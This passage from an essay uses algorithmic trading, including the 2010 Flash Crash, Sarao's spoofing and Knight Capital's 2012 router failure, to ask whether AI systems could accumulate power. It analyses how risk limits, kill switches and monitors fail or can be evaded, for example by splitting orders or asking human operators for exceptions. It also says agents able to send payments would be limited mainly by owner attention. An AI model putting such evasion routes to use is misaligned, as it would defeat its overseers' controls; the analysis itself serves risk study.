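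The timing is harder to explain, because more than half of the program's sales came after 2:45, when prices were rising, and its individual trades did not line up with all the moves in the E-mini. Berman replied that the order worked by changing how other traders behaved, an effect that took several minutes to spread through the market. He may well be right, but his explanation is difficult to test because an effect with a flexible delay can fit many price patterns.

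Researchers also disagree about how the program sold. The data firm Nanex argued that the program only placed orders that waited for buyers, which would make it a less plausible cause of the fall. Menkveld and Yueshen, who studied the program's own trades, found that half of its sell orders were limit orders and half market orders. In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (2019), they argue that the usual arbitrage between the E-mini and the stock market broke down, so the program had to rely on buyers in the futures market alone. They call their evidence for this suggestive.

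In a study of exchange-traded funds, Madhavan (2012) found that the spread of trading across many venues helps explain the most extreme moves in individual securities. His finding concerns a later stage of the crash than the program's selling, so both explanations can be true. Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, gave a sensible summary in *Crash Cart* (2010): "there was no one culprit". The sell program probably started the steepest part of the fall, but it would have done far less damage if buy orders had not already been disappearing.

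### The case against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, American authorities accused another trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before anyone can accept them. Sarao traded E-minis from London, where he was his firm's only employee. Other traders and their programs treat a large sell order as a sign that many contracts are about to come onto the market, so they lower their prices and the spoofer can buy for less. The CFTC (2015) alleged that Sarao's orders contributed to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders, which in turn contributed to the conditions that led to the crash.

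Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in November 2016 and agreed to forfeit $12.9 million (Bloomberg, *Flash Crash Trader Sarao Pleads Guilty to Fraud, Spoofing*). The consent order settling the CFTC's separate civil case (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2016) imposed a $25.7 million penalty, required him to give up about $12.9 million in profits, and banned him from trading in the markets the CFTC oversees.

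According to the order, Sarao worked with programmers to build a program that placed four to six very large sell orders, usually starting three or four price steps above the best offer. When the market moved, the program moved the orders with it, on average within half a second, so that they stayed visible but unlikely to be filled. He turned it on and off by clicking a button. He used it 3,653 times over several years, and only 90 of its 19,888 orders resulted in a trade.

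On May 6, he ran this program without a break from 12:17 to 2:40 p.m. Eastern time, far longer than the average of seven minutes. Its orders reached 3,600 contracts, worth about $200 million, and made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders in the book. By 2:40, they nearly equalled all the buy orders, according to the court. This comparison presumably covers only the visible price levels, since Berman counted about 15,000 contracts in the full book. Sarao also placed 135 large sell orders by hand from 1:33 to 2:45 and cancelled 132 of them before anyone traded against them.

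The investigators in 2010 had missed all this. James Moser, then the CFTC's acting chief economist, said they had the complete order book but did not look for spoofing because it was, in the words of Treasury & Risk (2015), "not on their radar". Kirilenko and colleagues could not have found it either, because their data covered only completed trades.

Sarao admitted that he had manipulated the E-mini's price on at least 12 days, including May 6, and had contributed to the imbalance in the order book. There was no trial, and the settlement forbids him to dispute the findings in public, so nobody has tested the causal claim in court. Neither the CFTC's complaint nor the court's order calls him the cause of the crash.

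FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case*, a legal commentary, argued that the settlement undermines the link between Sarao's spoofing and the crash. Sarao had done the same thing thousands of times, and only one of those days ended in a crash. This shows that his spoofing was not enough to cause a crash, but it could still have made one more likely on a day when buyers were scarce. The small size of the usual effect is a better reason to doubt the link. On average, the E-mini fell by a little more than one price step (0.25 points) while his program was running. On May 6, it fell by more than 200 steps, and the steepest part came after he had switched the program off, though he was still placing orders by hand. His orders probably made a fragile market somewhat worse, but nobody has shown by how much.

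### Who gained, and what stopped the fall

The programs involved in the crash followed simple rules. One sold at a rate of 9% of recent trading volume, others got rid of contracts after a few minutes, and many stopped quoting when they reached a preset limit. None of these rules was meant to cause a crash. Menkveld and Yueshen found that an event like this can be extremely costly for a large seller. Sarao's program did make money, because he had built it to profit from other traders' reactions. But the profits went to him, not to the program, and he could have spent them on something else until the authorities took them back.

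No program resisted the pause either, so the damage was passive in Carlsmith's terms. Programs could keep sending orders during those five seconds, but they could not make the exchange match them.

Whether the pause ended the fall is less certain, because nobody can know what would have happened without it. In their 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues argued that short pauses help because traders have to submit their orders for a common auction instead of racing to trade first. The figures are at least consistent with this. During the fall, fundamental sellers sold a net 84,000 contracts, while fundamental buyers bought only about 50,000. The sellers kept selling during the recovery, a net 110,000 contracts, but the buyers now bought just as many.

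The five-second pause was also easy to impose because every E-mini trade went through one company's computers. American shares traded on many venues, with no common pause for a single stock, and many reached their worst prices after the E-mini had begun to recover. Trading across many venues made the programs harder to stop in time, even though they did nothing to prevent it. The SEC approved pauses for individual stocks the following month.

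## Risk limits and their failure at Knight Capital in 2012

The exchange enforced the pause that interrupted the E-mini's fall in May 2010, so it worked on every program. Outside controls like this are the second possible explanation for why trading programs don't accumulate power. They include risk limits, which cap how much a program can order, hold or lose. Regulators introduced or tightened many of these controls after the 2010 crash. In August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in a morning because its risk limits could not block orders.

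### The controls on an order

Some controls act on an order before it reaches the exchange, and others act on the market after prices have moved.

| Control | Who sets it | What it measures | What it stops | Could the trading program alter it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits inside the program | The firm's developers and traders | The program's own orders, holdings and losses | The program's next order | Yes, if a fault or update affects the code containing the limit |
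| Pre-trade checks | The broker | Price, size, repetition and total exposure | Orders on their way to the exchange | No, if only the broker's risk staff can change the settings |
| Margin | Clearing houses, brokers and regulators | Possible losses compared with the trader's deposit | Positions the trader cannot afford | No, but its profits can add to the deposit |
| Kill switch | The firm, its broker or the exchange | Nothing, unless someone links it to a trigger | Waiting orders, new orders or both | Only if it has access to the command that lifts the block |
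| Single-stock price bands | Exchanges, with the SEC's approval | A stock's price compared with its recent average | Trades outside the bands | No, but its trades affect the average |
| Market-wide circuit breaker | Exchanges, with the SEC's approval | The day's fall in the S&P 500 index | All trading in American shares | No, but its sales can help trigger it |

Suppose a program should buy 500 shares at $20.02, but a fault makes it order 500,000, worth about $10 million. A 1,000-share limit in the program would stop the order, unless the same fault had changed the limit. If the order reaches the broker, the broker's computer checks it against a separate limit, perhaps 10,000 shares, and rejects it.

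If a fault makes the program send the correct order a thousand times, each order passes the size check. To stop them, the broker's system has to detect the repetition or compare the orders' total with a cap.

Margin is the deposit a trader must keep against possible losses. A broker can check each customer order against the money in the account, but the clearing houses that guarantee trades between large firms usually recalculate deposits only once or a few times a day. They can limit the positions a firm holds overnight but can't control its program's trades from minute to minute.

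A kill switch cannot reverse completed trades, so the firm still owns whatever the program has bought. A firm that relies on Nasdaq's blocking message also has to make sure that the blocked program cannot send the message that lifts the block.

Price bands are meant to prevent absurd trades like those of 2010. For large companies, exchanges usually reject trades more than 5% above or below the average price of the previous five minutes. If the market stays at the edge of a band for 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes. The SEC approved the system, called limit up-limit down (LULD), as a pilot in May 2012. The LULD Plan's *LULD 2025 Annual Report* found no need to recalibrate the bands.

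In 2026, the SEC also approved price bands for overnight trading, which the exchanges expected to begin on December 6, according to a filing the SEC published. FindKnowDo's *Exchanges Propose Price-Band Protections for Overnight Stock Trading* explains that each stock's main exchange would calculate its bands between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m.

The market-wide circuit breaker halts share trading when the S&P 500 falls a set percentage below its previous close. Under thresholds the SEC approved in 2012, a fall of 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m. halts trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The breaker halted trading on four days in March 2020.

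### What the rules require of firms

The main American rule on pre-trade checks is SEC Rule 15c3-5, usually called the Market Access Rule. The SEC adopted it in November 2010, and it applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or a similar trading venue. Staff at the agency set out its requirements in the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014). A broker must have controls designed to reject:

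- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset limit on credit or capital
- orders with an unreasonable price or size, whether alone or combined with others over a short period
- orders that appear to be duplicates
- orders that would break a regulation, for example because the customer may not trade that stock

The rule covers orders that people type, orders that programs generate, and market makers' quotes. It does not cover ordinary futures, so it would not have applied to the E-mini sale in 2010.

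The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) requires these controls to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions. A broker may buy the checking software from another company, but that company must be independent of the customer whose orders it checks. Only the broker can change a customer's credit limit during the day, so a customer's trading program cannot directly raise its own limit. But when a broker trades for itself, the program and the limit belong to the same firm, and their separation depends on how the firm organises its staff and computers.

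The rule sets no dollar amounts, so each broker chooses its own limits and must be able to justify them. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

Brokers still make basic mistakes with these controls. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), from the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, describes firms that set limits unreasonable for their business or left certain order types out of their price checks. Others had no adequate procedure for approving temporary limit increases or making sure they were reversed.

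The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) is more specific about the mechanisms. It requires a firm that trades by algorithm to block orders with unreasonable prices, cap the value and volume of an order, and limit how many messages it sends. The firm must also count how often a strategy repeats. After a preset number of times, the trading system has to shut down until a designated employee turns it back on. The requirements cover all financial instruments, including futures.

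The same regulation requires a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of the firm's waiting orders. The trader in charge of an algorithm must monitor it in real time, and so must risk staff who do not report to that trader. The monitoring systems must produce an alert within five seconds of a relevant event.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) separately required European exchanges to limit how many orders each member could send per second and to have mechanisms for managing volatility. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, drafted a revised version with new circuit-breaker provisions in its *Final Report on SI notification, volume cap and circuit breakers* (2025).

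A crash in Nordic share prices in 2022 led ESMA and national regulators to examine how firms used their pre-trade checks. Most firms had them, but practices differed and were not always robust. The resulting *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (ESMA, 2026) is not binding, but it explains how regulators expect firms to apply the rules.

ESMA distinguishes soft blocks from hard blocks. A soft block warns a trader, who can still send the order. A hard block is a limit that the trader cannot override or avoid by splitting the order into smaller ones. Firms must have hard blocks, and ESMA strongly recommends soft blocks too. It also expects firms to take account of trading signals from machine learning, including generative AI, when they design these checks.

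### The fault in Knight's router

Knight handled about 10% of trading in listed American shares in 2011 and 2012, for itself and its customers. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), is the fullest account of its failure. Knight neither admitted nor denied the order's findings.

The fault was in an order router called SMARS. It received "parent" orders from Knight's other systems and split them into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to exchanges and other trading venues. The router's servers still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003.

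Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005, Knight's engineers moved the counting to an earlier stage in the router's code. They did not retest Power Peg, so nobody discovered that it would now keep trading after the parent order was complete.

For a customer's order to buy 500 shares, the original function might have sent a child order for 100, recorded the trade, and reduced the remaining quantity to 400. After five such trades, the quantity would have been zero. Without the count, the function kept sending child orders as if the whole order were still unfilled, however many shares it had bought.

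In July 2012, Knight prepared for a New York Stock Exchange program for retail customers' orders that would begin on August 1. Its developers wrote new router code and reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once activated Power Peg. They intended to delete Power Peg at the same time so the flag would activate the new function instead.

Knight began installing the code on July 27, a few servers at a time. A technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check, and nobody noticed. The flag now activated the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

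### The morning of August 1

At about 8:01 a.m., when orders for pre-market trading reached the router, an internal system began sending the first warnings, which were emails that named the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and the staff who received them generally did not read them.

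When the market opened, seven servers processed the new orders correctly, but the eighth sent child orders without stopping. Another part of Knight's systems had recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this information to the router.

Senior staff quickly saw large positions building up in the "33 Account". This account temporarily held positions from several sources, including trades that Knight's systems could not match to an unfilled order, so the staff could not immediately tell what was causing the increase.

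Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers tried to find the problem while the router went on trading. Undoing the most recent change is a natural response to a software fault, and they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This exposed the old Power Peg code, which further customer orders then activated on those servers too.

Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. In that time, Power Peg processed 212 customer orders and produced about 4 million executions, involving 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight accidentally bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold short about $3.15 billion in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

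On average, each customer order led to almost 19,000 trades, and the router completed about 1,500 trades a second. The average trade was for about 100 shares, so a limit on the size of each order the router sent would probably have stopped none of them.

Controls that depend on market prices would also have missed much of the problem. Knight contributed to price moves of more than 5% in 75 stocks, and more than 10% in 37 of these. Exchanges had not yet introduced price bands, and many of the other stocks might never have reached the edge of one. A market-wide circuit breaker would have detected little, because Knight's purchases and short sales were nearly equal in value and their effects on a broad index would have largely cancelled out.

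Other traders gained or lost depending on which side of these price moves they were on. In October 2013, Knight agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its controls and to pay a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of what it had already lost. The SEC (2013) said the case was its first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule.

### Which controls would have stopped it

Knight had several chances to prevent or reduce the loss. The table lists the missing controls in the order in which they could have worked.

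| When | Missing control | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Removing unused code | The flag would have had no old function to activate |
| 2005 | Retesting Power Peg after the change | A test could have revealed that it no longer stopped |
| Late July 2012 | A second person checking the installation | The check could have found the missed server |
| August 1, 8:01 to 9:30 a.m. | Treating the error emails as alerts | Staff could have fixed the fault before the opening |
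| As soon as an order was overfilled | Comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it | The router could have stopped sending excess orders |
| Soon after the opening | A firm-wide capital limit that could block orders | The positions would have stopped growing at the limit |
| During the 45 minutes | Instructions for disconnecting a faulty system | Staff could have ended the trading sooner |

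A second check of the servers would probably have taken the least effort of these controls, and the SEC said that it could have averted the event. But it would have caught only an installation error, whereas comparing the router's output with its input would have caught excess orders from any cause. For a 500-share parent order, the comparison would have revealed the problem as soon as the child orders added up to more than 500 shares. ESMA now expects firms to make this cumulative check, specifically to prevent loops.

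Knight checked for erroneous orders before they reached the router, but the customers' orders were correct at that stage. The error arose when the router split them into child orders. One price control covered child orders, but it did not apply to orders for the exchange's opening auction that Knight had received before the market opened, which included the 212 orders. Knight's controls therefore had a gap at the last point before its orders reached the market.

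An earlier mistake could have led Knight to find the gap. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally used data from a weekend test to quote real prices on Monday morning, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but didn't examine whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. Its review under the Market Access Rule had the same weakness. Staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

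### A limit must be able to stop orders

The 33 Account had a $2 million limit. Knight's positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so if they all went into this account at an even pace, they passed the limit in less than a second. Growth may have been slower before the attempted fix, but even at a tenth of the average pace, the positions would have passed the limit in about eight seconds.

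Knight had not connected the account's limit to the system that sent orders, so nothing happened when the account passed it. Knight's main risk monitor, PMON, showed positions only after the trades happened. It did not issue automatic alerts or display the limits, so the person watching had to know them already. When trading was heavy, PMON also fell behind and its reports became inaccurate.

Knight lost a total of about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions. The same percentage of $2 million would have been about $140,000. A $2 million limit might have interrupted legitimate trading too often, since the account had other uses. But even a $100 million limit would have reduced the loss to roughly $7 million, if it had blocked further orders.

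One of Knight's trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded a loss limit, but for the router, Knight relied on people to notice a problem and respond. At about 1,500 trades a second, the router would make nearly 90,000 more trades if a person took one minute to understand a warning and act on it.

FINRA now recommends that brokers regularly test whether their hard blocks trigger. This is more useful than confirming that a limit exists, which is roughly what Knight's reviewers did. A broker could, for example, send an order just above the limit in a test system and see whether it gets through.

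### Risk systems are software too

In an online debate about AI risk, one participant gave algorithmic trading as an example of companies trusting software with enormous sums. Another replied that separate risk systems constrain trading programs. The first answered that companies are still trusting software if the risk systems are software too.

Knight's case partly supports the objection. Power Peg's share count was a software safeguard, and an engineering change disabled it. PMON, which was supposed to reveal the trading fault, was also more likely to become inaccurate in heavy trading, so the heavy trading that the fault caused made PMON less reliable.

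Separate software for risk limits still helps if it does not fail at the same time as the trading program. Suppose each fails on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both happen on only one day in a million. But if a single bad update causes both, they could happen together on one day in 1,000, and the separate software would add almost no protection.

A risk system therefore helps less the more it shares with the program it controls, because shared code, price data or update procedures can make both fail together. FINRA recommends, for example, that a price check have a backup data source. The European requirement for independent monitoring addresses a similar problem with people, since a trader whose program is making money may be reluctant to stop it.

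Risk checks can also be much simpler than the programs they control. A program that forecasts prices may depend on thousands of learned parameters, and nobody can test it in every market. A system can enforce a cap on total orders by adding up their value and comparing the sum with the cap. Engineers can still connect this check incorrectly or set the wrong cap, but they can test it far more thoroughly than the forecasting program.

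A program could evade a limit on order size by splitting a large order in two. If the limit is $1 million per order, two orders of $600,000 would both get through, but together they would exceed a $1 million limit on the total. The program could evade the limit on the total only if its orders went through several systems that did not combine their totals. FINRA has criticised firms for this weakness, but an ordinary trading program cannot open extra accounts to exploit it.

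The people who operate the limits may be easier to get around than the software. In Europe, a firm can send a blocked order in exceptional cases if its risk staff verify it and a designated person authorises it. American brokers can temporarily raise a customer's credit limit. Traders can request either exception for a program that has no means of doing so because it can only send orders.

### How losses limit a program

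A trading program needs money to affect a market, so a fault that loses money reduces what the program can do next. Suppose a firm has $100 million in capital and may hold positions worth up to ten times its capital. If it loses $50 million, its limit falls from $1 billion to $500 million. If the losses continue, the firm eventually runs out of capital, or other firms refuse to guarantee its trades.

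Knight's staff stopped the router before this happened, but the firm barely survived. It needed about $400 million from outside investors within days, and it merged with a rival, GETCO, the following July. Power Peg had generated billions of dollars of trades without gaining any money to keep trading. An error like this can be very destructive, but it cannot grow indefinitely because it uses up the capital it depends on.

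This protection may take effect only after other traders, customers or lenders have lost money, and it does not stop harmful programs that make money. Navinder Sarao could use his spoofing program for years partly because it was profitable.

Ordinary risk limits can rise as a program makes money. European firms must base their market and credit limits partly on their capital, and the SEC expects American brokers to consider a customer's financial condition, so profits left in the account can justify larger positions. Risk limits can keep a faulty program from doing unlimited damage, but they don't explain why a successful one wouldn't keep getting richer.

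## Why trading profits stop growing and who keeps them

A trading program's percentage return falls as it trades larger amounts, because its own orders push prices further against it, and as other traders find the opportunities it has been using. Without this decline, a program that earned 50% a year and reinvested everything would turn $1 million into about $192 billion in 30 years, even under a risk limit that rose with its capital. The program's owners keep whatever profit is left.

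### How far a large order moves the price

A large order has a market impact even when a program splits it into small pieces. Researchers have measured this impact in many markets, and most of their results fit a formula called the square-root law:

price move ≈ cσ√(Q/V)

Q is the value of the whole order, and V is the value of all trading in the stock on a normal day. σ is the stock's daily volatility, the typical size of its price move in a day as a percentage of the price. The constant c is usually near 1.

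Suppose a stock trades $1 billion a day and typically moves 2%. Under the square-root law with c = 1, buying $10 million of it raises the price by about 0.2%, and buying $40 million raises it by about 0.4%. In Almgren and Chriss's model, where impact is proportional to trading speed, buying four times as much in the same time would have four times the impact. Impact grows more slowly with order size under the square-root law, but large orders still cost more per dollar than small ones.

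In the most complete test, *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, Sato and Kanazawa (2024) used records of every account that traded on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. They treated a trader's consecutive market orders in the same direction as parts of one large order of size Q, and estimated the power of Q that best fitted the price moves, where 0.5 means a square root and 1 means simple proportion. Across 2,299 samples, each covering one stock in one of two periods, the average was 0.489. Simulated prices that followed an exact square root gave the same average, so the small shortfall probably comes from the estimation method. The average for 1,293 active traders was 0.493, which suggests the law holds for very different trading strategies.

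Evidence from other markets is more limited but consistent. Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, reconstructed about 1,000 large orders in Apple shares from Nasdaq's public data. The best-fitting power was 0.50, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.66. The interval is wide, but it rules out price impact growing in proportion to order size. The test covers only one stock.

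*Generating realistic metaorders from public data* (2025) took real trades in futures on a European share index, assigned them to imaginary traders, and grouped them into about three million artificial orders. The price moves grew with the square root of order size over a ten-thousandfold range of sizes. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) used Tokyo data that identified the real traders. When the researchers scrambled the identities, the resulting orders moved prices as much as real ones. They take this as evidence that price impact comes from the buying and selling itself and not from what the traders know. If they are right, a program with excellent forecasts pays as much to trade a given amount as one with useless forecasts.

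Researchers still disagree about why the law takes this form. *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (2026) objects that one recent derivation assumes an order's average impact is about as large as the random price fluctuations over the same trades, which is not true in general. A limit on trading profits requires only that the cost per dollar keeps rising with order size, which nobody in this dispute denies.

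### The most profitable amount to trade

Suppose a program can predict a stock's price well enough to gain an average of e per dollar traded, before market impact. Traders call this its edge. If the square-root formula also gives the average cost per dollar, the program's expected profit is

eQ − cσQ√(Q/V)

The first term grows in proportion to Q, while the second grows faster, so the profit rises to a peak and then falls. At the peak, trading one more dollar gains as much as it costs. That dollar costs 1.5 times the average, because it also worsens the price of the rest of the order. Setting e equal to 1.5cσ√(Q/V) gives the best size:

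Q/V = (2e/3cσ)²

Take the same stock, with V = $1 billion, σ = 2% and c = 1, and a program with an edge of 0.2%.

| Amount traded | Gain before impact | Cost of impact | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $200 | $20 | $180 |
| $1 million | $2,000 | $632 | $1,368 |
| $4.4 million | $8,889 | $5,926 | $2,963 |
| $10 million | $20,000 | $20,000 | $0 |
| $20 million | $40,000 | $56,569 | −$16,569 |
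| $100 million | $200,000 | $632,456 | −$432,456 |

The best size is about $4.4 million, or 0.44% of the day's trading, and the profit is about $3,000 a day. The $4.4 million is the strategy's capacity, and money beyond it adds no profit. A trader with $5 million and a trader with $5 billion would both make about $750,000 a year from this stock, which is a return of about 15% for the first and 0.015% for the second.

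The ceiling depends heavily on c. The studies measure how far the price has moved by the end of an order, but the early pieces trade at better prices. If the price also follows a square root during the order, as researchers have observed, the average cost is two-thirds of the final move. Sato and Kanazawa's average c was 0.84 across stocks and 1.5 across traders, so the constant for the average cost would be between about 0.56 and 1. At 0.56, the best size rises to $14 million and the daily profit to about $9,400. Vasaikar's lower estimates for Apple would multiply the example's profit by 5 to 20.

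However, the example ignores the cost of closing the position. If selling the shares has the same impact as buying them, the cost doubles, and both the best size and the profit fall to a quarter of the figures in the table.

A firm can get around the limit on one stock by trading many. A thousand separate opportunities like this one would earn about $3 million a day, or $750 million a year. Once each opportunity is fully funded, the firm grows by adding markets and strategies, because leaving profits in the account no longer increases its earnings.

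### What a better forecaster could earn

Substituting the best size back into the profit formula gives the highest possible profit:

4e³V/(27c²σ²)

Profit grows with the cube of the edge. A program with twice the edge can trade four times as much and earn twice as much on each dollar traded, so it makes eight times the profit.

| Edge | Best size | Profit per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1.1 million | $370 |
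| 0.2% | $4.4 million | $2,963 |
| 0.4% | $17.8 million | $23,700 |
| 1% | $111 million | $370,000 |

Market impact is therefore a weaker safeguard than it first appears. If a stock's daily moves follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2%, a trader who always knew whether it would rise or fall the next day would have an edge of about 1.6%, the average size of a move. The most profitable order would be about $284 million, and the profit about $1.5 million a day. Across 500 such stocks, this comes to roughly $190 billion a year, or nearly $50 billion if closing each position costs as much as opening it. By comparison, the whole industry of non-bank trading firms had record revenue of $114 billion in 2025, according to Hedgeweek.

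Nobody can forecast that well, and the calculation stretches the formula to orders worth more than a quarter of a day's trading. Other traders would also notice someone who was always right and change their prices. But the ceiling on profits depends on how good the forecasts are, so the modest size of today's strategies is poor evidence about what a much better trader could earn.

### Competition for the same edge

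The worked example assumes that only one program has found the opportunity. Suppose instead that several programs have the same forecast, trade at the same time, and all pay the average cost set by their combined orders. Each picks the size that is best for itself, given what the others do. With n programs, the total amount traded is

V(e/cσ)² / (1 + 1/2n)²

and their combined profit is that amount multiplied by e/(2n + 1).

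| Programs | Total traded | Combined profit | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.4 million | $2,963 | $2,963 |
| 2 | $6.4 million | $2,560 | $1,280 |
| 10 | $9.1 million | $864 | $86 |
| 100 | $9.9 million | $99 | $1 |

When a second program trades on the same forecast, the first loses more than half its profit. With 100 programs, there is almost no profit left to share, even though each program behaves sensibly and the forecast is as accurate as before. The profit disappears because the programs' own buying moves the price to the predicted level.

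Faster programs reduce what slower ones can earn. If a stock is about to rise from $20.00 to $20.06 and a faster program has already pushed it to $20.03, the slower program has half its original edge. By the cube rule, its maximum profit falls to an eighth of what it was.

Rivals can compete with a trading program without stealing its code. They can buy the same data, hire people who have worked on similar problems, or find the same pattern in past prices. A firm therefore has to keep finding new advantages to earn the same amount.

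Traders who pursue the same opportunity can also worsen each other's prices when they exit. Reuters reported in *Hedge funds' 2026 gains dented by tech trades in July, JPMorgan says* (2026) that crowded bets on technology stocks kept funds from selling at better prices when the market turned. A fund that calculated its exit cost from its own position alone would have underestimated it, because many others were selling the same shares.

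Market makers face a different limit on their profits because they mostly wait for other people to trade with them. More capital helps them hold larger positions, but it doesn't make investors want to trade more, and a rival with a narrower gap between its buying and selling prices can take their customers.

Citadel Securities, one of the largest market makers, shows how much trading revenue depends on the amount of trading. In the second quarter of 2026, when prices were volatile, its trading revenue more than tripled from a year earlier to $7.3 billion, according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel Securities posts record $7.3bn trading revenue*. In the third quarter, it was a little over $3.4 billion, according to Sing Tao Daily's *城堡證券淨交易收入 前三季超過150億元* (2026). Revenue would not have fallen by more than half in three months if the firm simply earned a steady return on a growing pile of money.

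But competition has not eliminated these firms' profits. Bloomberg's *Citadel Securities Nets Record $12 Billion Trading Haul* (2026) reports that the firm brought in $9.7 billion in 2024 and $12.2 billion in 2025. It brought in more than $15 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The table's hundred identical programs are a simplification. In real markets, few firms can afford the fastest connections, and customers pay to trade immediately, particularly when prices are moving quickly. Competition limits what a firm can earn from any one strategy, but a firm with many strategies and expensive equipment can remain very profitable for decades.

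### The Medallion fund

The best-known example of a capped strategy is Medallion, a fund run by Renaissance Technologies, the firm founded by the mathematician Jim Simons. It trades shares, bonds, commodities and currencies by algorithm. *The Number That Shouldn't Exist*, a business profile from Faster Than Normal, reports that Medallion returned an average of about 66% a year before fees and 39% after fees from 1988 to 2023, and puts its total trading profit at well over $100 billion. These figures are approximate because the fund is secretive, but nobody seems to doubt that its record is extraordinary.

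At 66% a year, $10 billion would grow to about $1.6 trillion in ten years. Medallion has never come close to that size. Simons believed the firm's algorithms would stop working if the fund grew too large, according to his obituary in Fortune (2024). He stopped accepting new money from clients in 1993 and removed all outside investors in 2005. He also returned the profits every year, which kept the fund at around $10 billion.

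According to Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020), Medallion had not grown large enough to buy Saudi Arabia, despite its returns, because it pays out nearly all its profits to stay small. A $10 billion fund that gains 66% a year and pays out all its profits makes $66 billion in ten years, about 4% of what it would make by reinvesting them.

Renaissance's staff removed the outside investors and also took their own profits out of the fund, which makes sense if the next billion dollars would have earned much less. Wanting to keep a profitable fund for themselves would explain only why they removed the outsiders, because people would normally leave their money in a fund that earns 66% a year. Some of the staff presumably also wanted money to spend or to invest more safely.

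A rougher comparison is between Medallion and Renaissance's other funds. In 2009, Medallion gained 41% after fees, while RIEF, a Renaissance fund for outside investors, lost money for the third year in a row (Institutional Investor, *Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund rises 41% in 2009, RIEF falls*, 2010). In 2020, Medallion gained 76%, while the firm's public funds had double-digit losses. The public funds used different strategies, so these gaps do not measure the effect of size. But Renaissance earned fees on the outsiders' money, so it had a strong reason to invest that money in Medallion's strategies if they could have absorbed it.

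Medallion's owners chose to cap the fund's size. A less careful owner could have kept adding money, and the fund would probably have kept growing for a time at lower returns. Market impact would have slowed its growth without setting a precise maximum size.

### Who owns the profits

A trading program legally owns nothing. The account it trades in, and the cash and shares in that account, belong to a person or a company. The program is itself somebody's property, and if its owner deletes it, the money stays in the account.

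Medallion's gains went to people, and the algorithms that made the money had no control over how it was spent. The investors, nearly all of them employees, received the returns, and the firm took 5% of the fund's assets and 44% of its profits as fees. On a $10 billion fund that gains 66%, those fees would exceed $3 billion a year. Morningstar remarked that the employees were effectively taxing themselves, with the money going back to the firm that paid them. According to BloombergQuint's *How Renaissance's Medallion Fund Became Finance's Blackest Box*, so many employees live in mansions in one nearby village that locals call it the "Renaissance Riviera".

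A firm that owns a trading program is also responsible for what it does. The SEC held Knight Capital responsible for the orders its router sent in 2012, although nobody at the firm had intended them. This liability gives firms a strong reason to watch their programs and stop them when they go wrong, even though Knight did both badly.

Legal ownership is a weaker barrier than it may seem, because people can spend money they don't own. A thief with the password to a bank account can spend the balance before the owner notices. Ownership has kept money from trading programs partly because they can't send a message that would transfer it, and partly because nothing in them represents a use for it. A system that could send payments would be limited more by its owner's attention than by property law, and this becomes a practical issue with language-model agents.

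Ownership still matters because it determines who plans how to use the money. Jane Street, a trading firm that completes thousands of trades within milliseconds, had $39.6 billion of trading revenue in 2025, more than Goldman Sachs or JPMorgan. *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026) reported that the firm had made over $40 billion more by mid-August 2026, despite losing about $15 billion in July. These figures include gains and losses on long-term investments, so they overstate what its rapid trading earns.

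Jane Street used trading profits to buy early stakes in the AI company Anthropic and in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. It also put $2.5 billion into Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that bets on AI, and that stake was worth $10 billion at one point in 2026, according to eFinancialCareers. Jane Street lost up to $7 billion on the fund when its value fell in July. But Turner Batty, one of Jane Street's partners, said the firm's short-term trading that month seemed "more profitable than ever".

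### The firm and its programs as one agent

Power may lie in a trading firm and its programs together, rather than in the programs themselves. The programs can supply speed and accurate forecasts, while the people around them supply the plans and the understanding of what money can do. Together they can outperform rivals at a profitable task, make long-term plans, and understand the value of gaining and keeping resources. These abilities are close to Carlsmith's three conditions, and by this standard firms and their programs have been accumulating power for decades.

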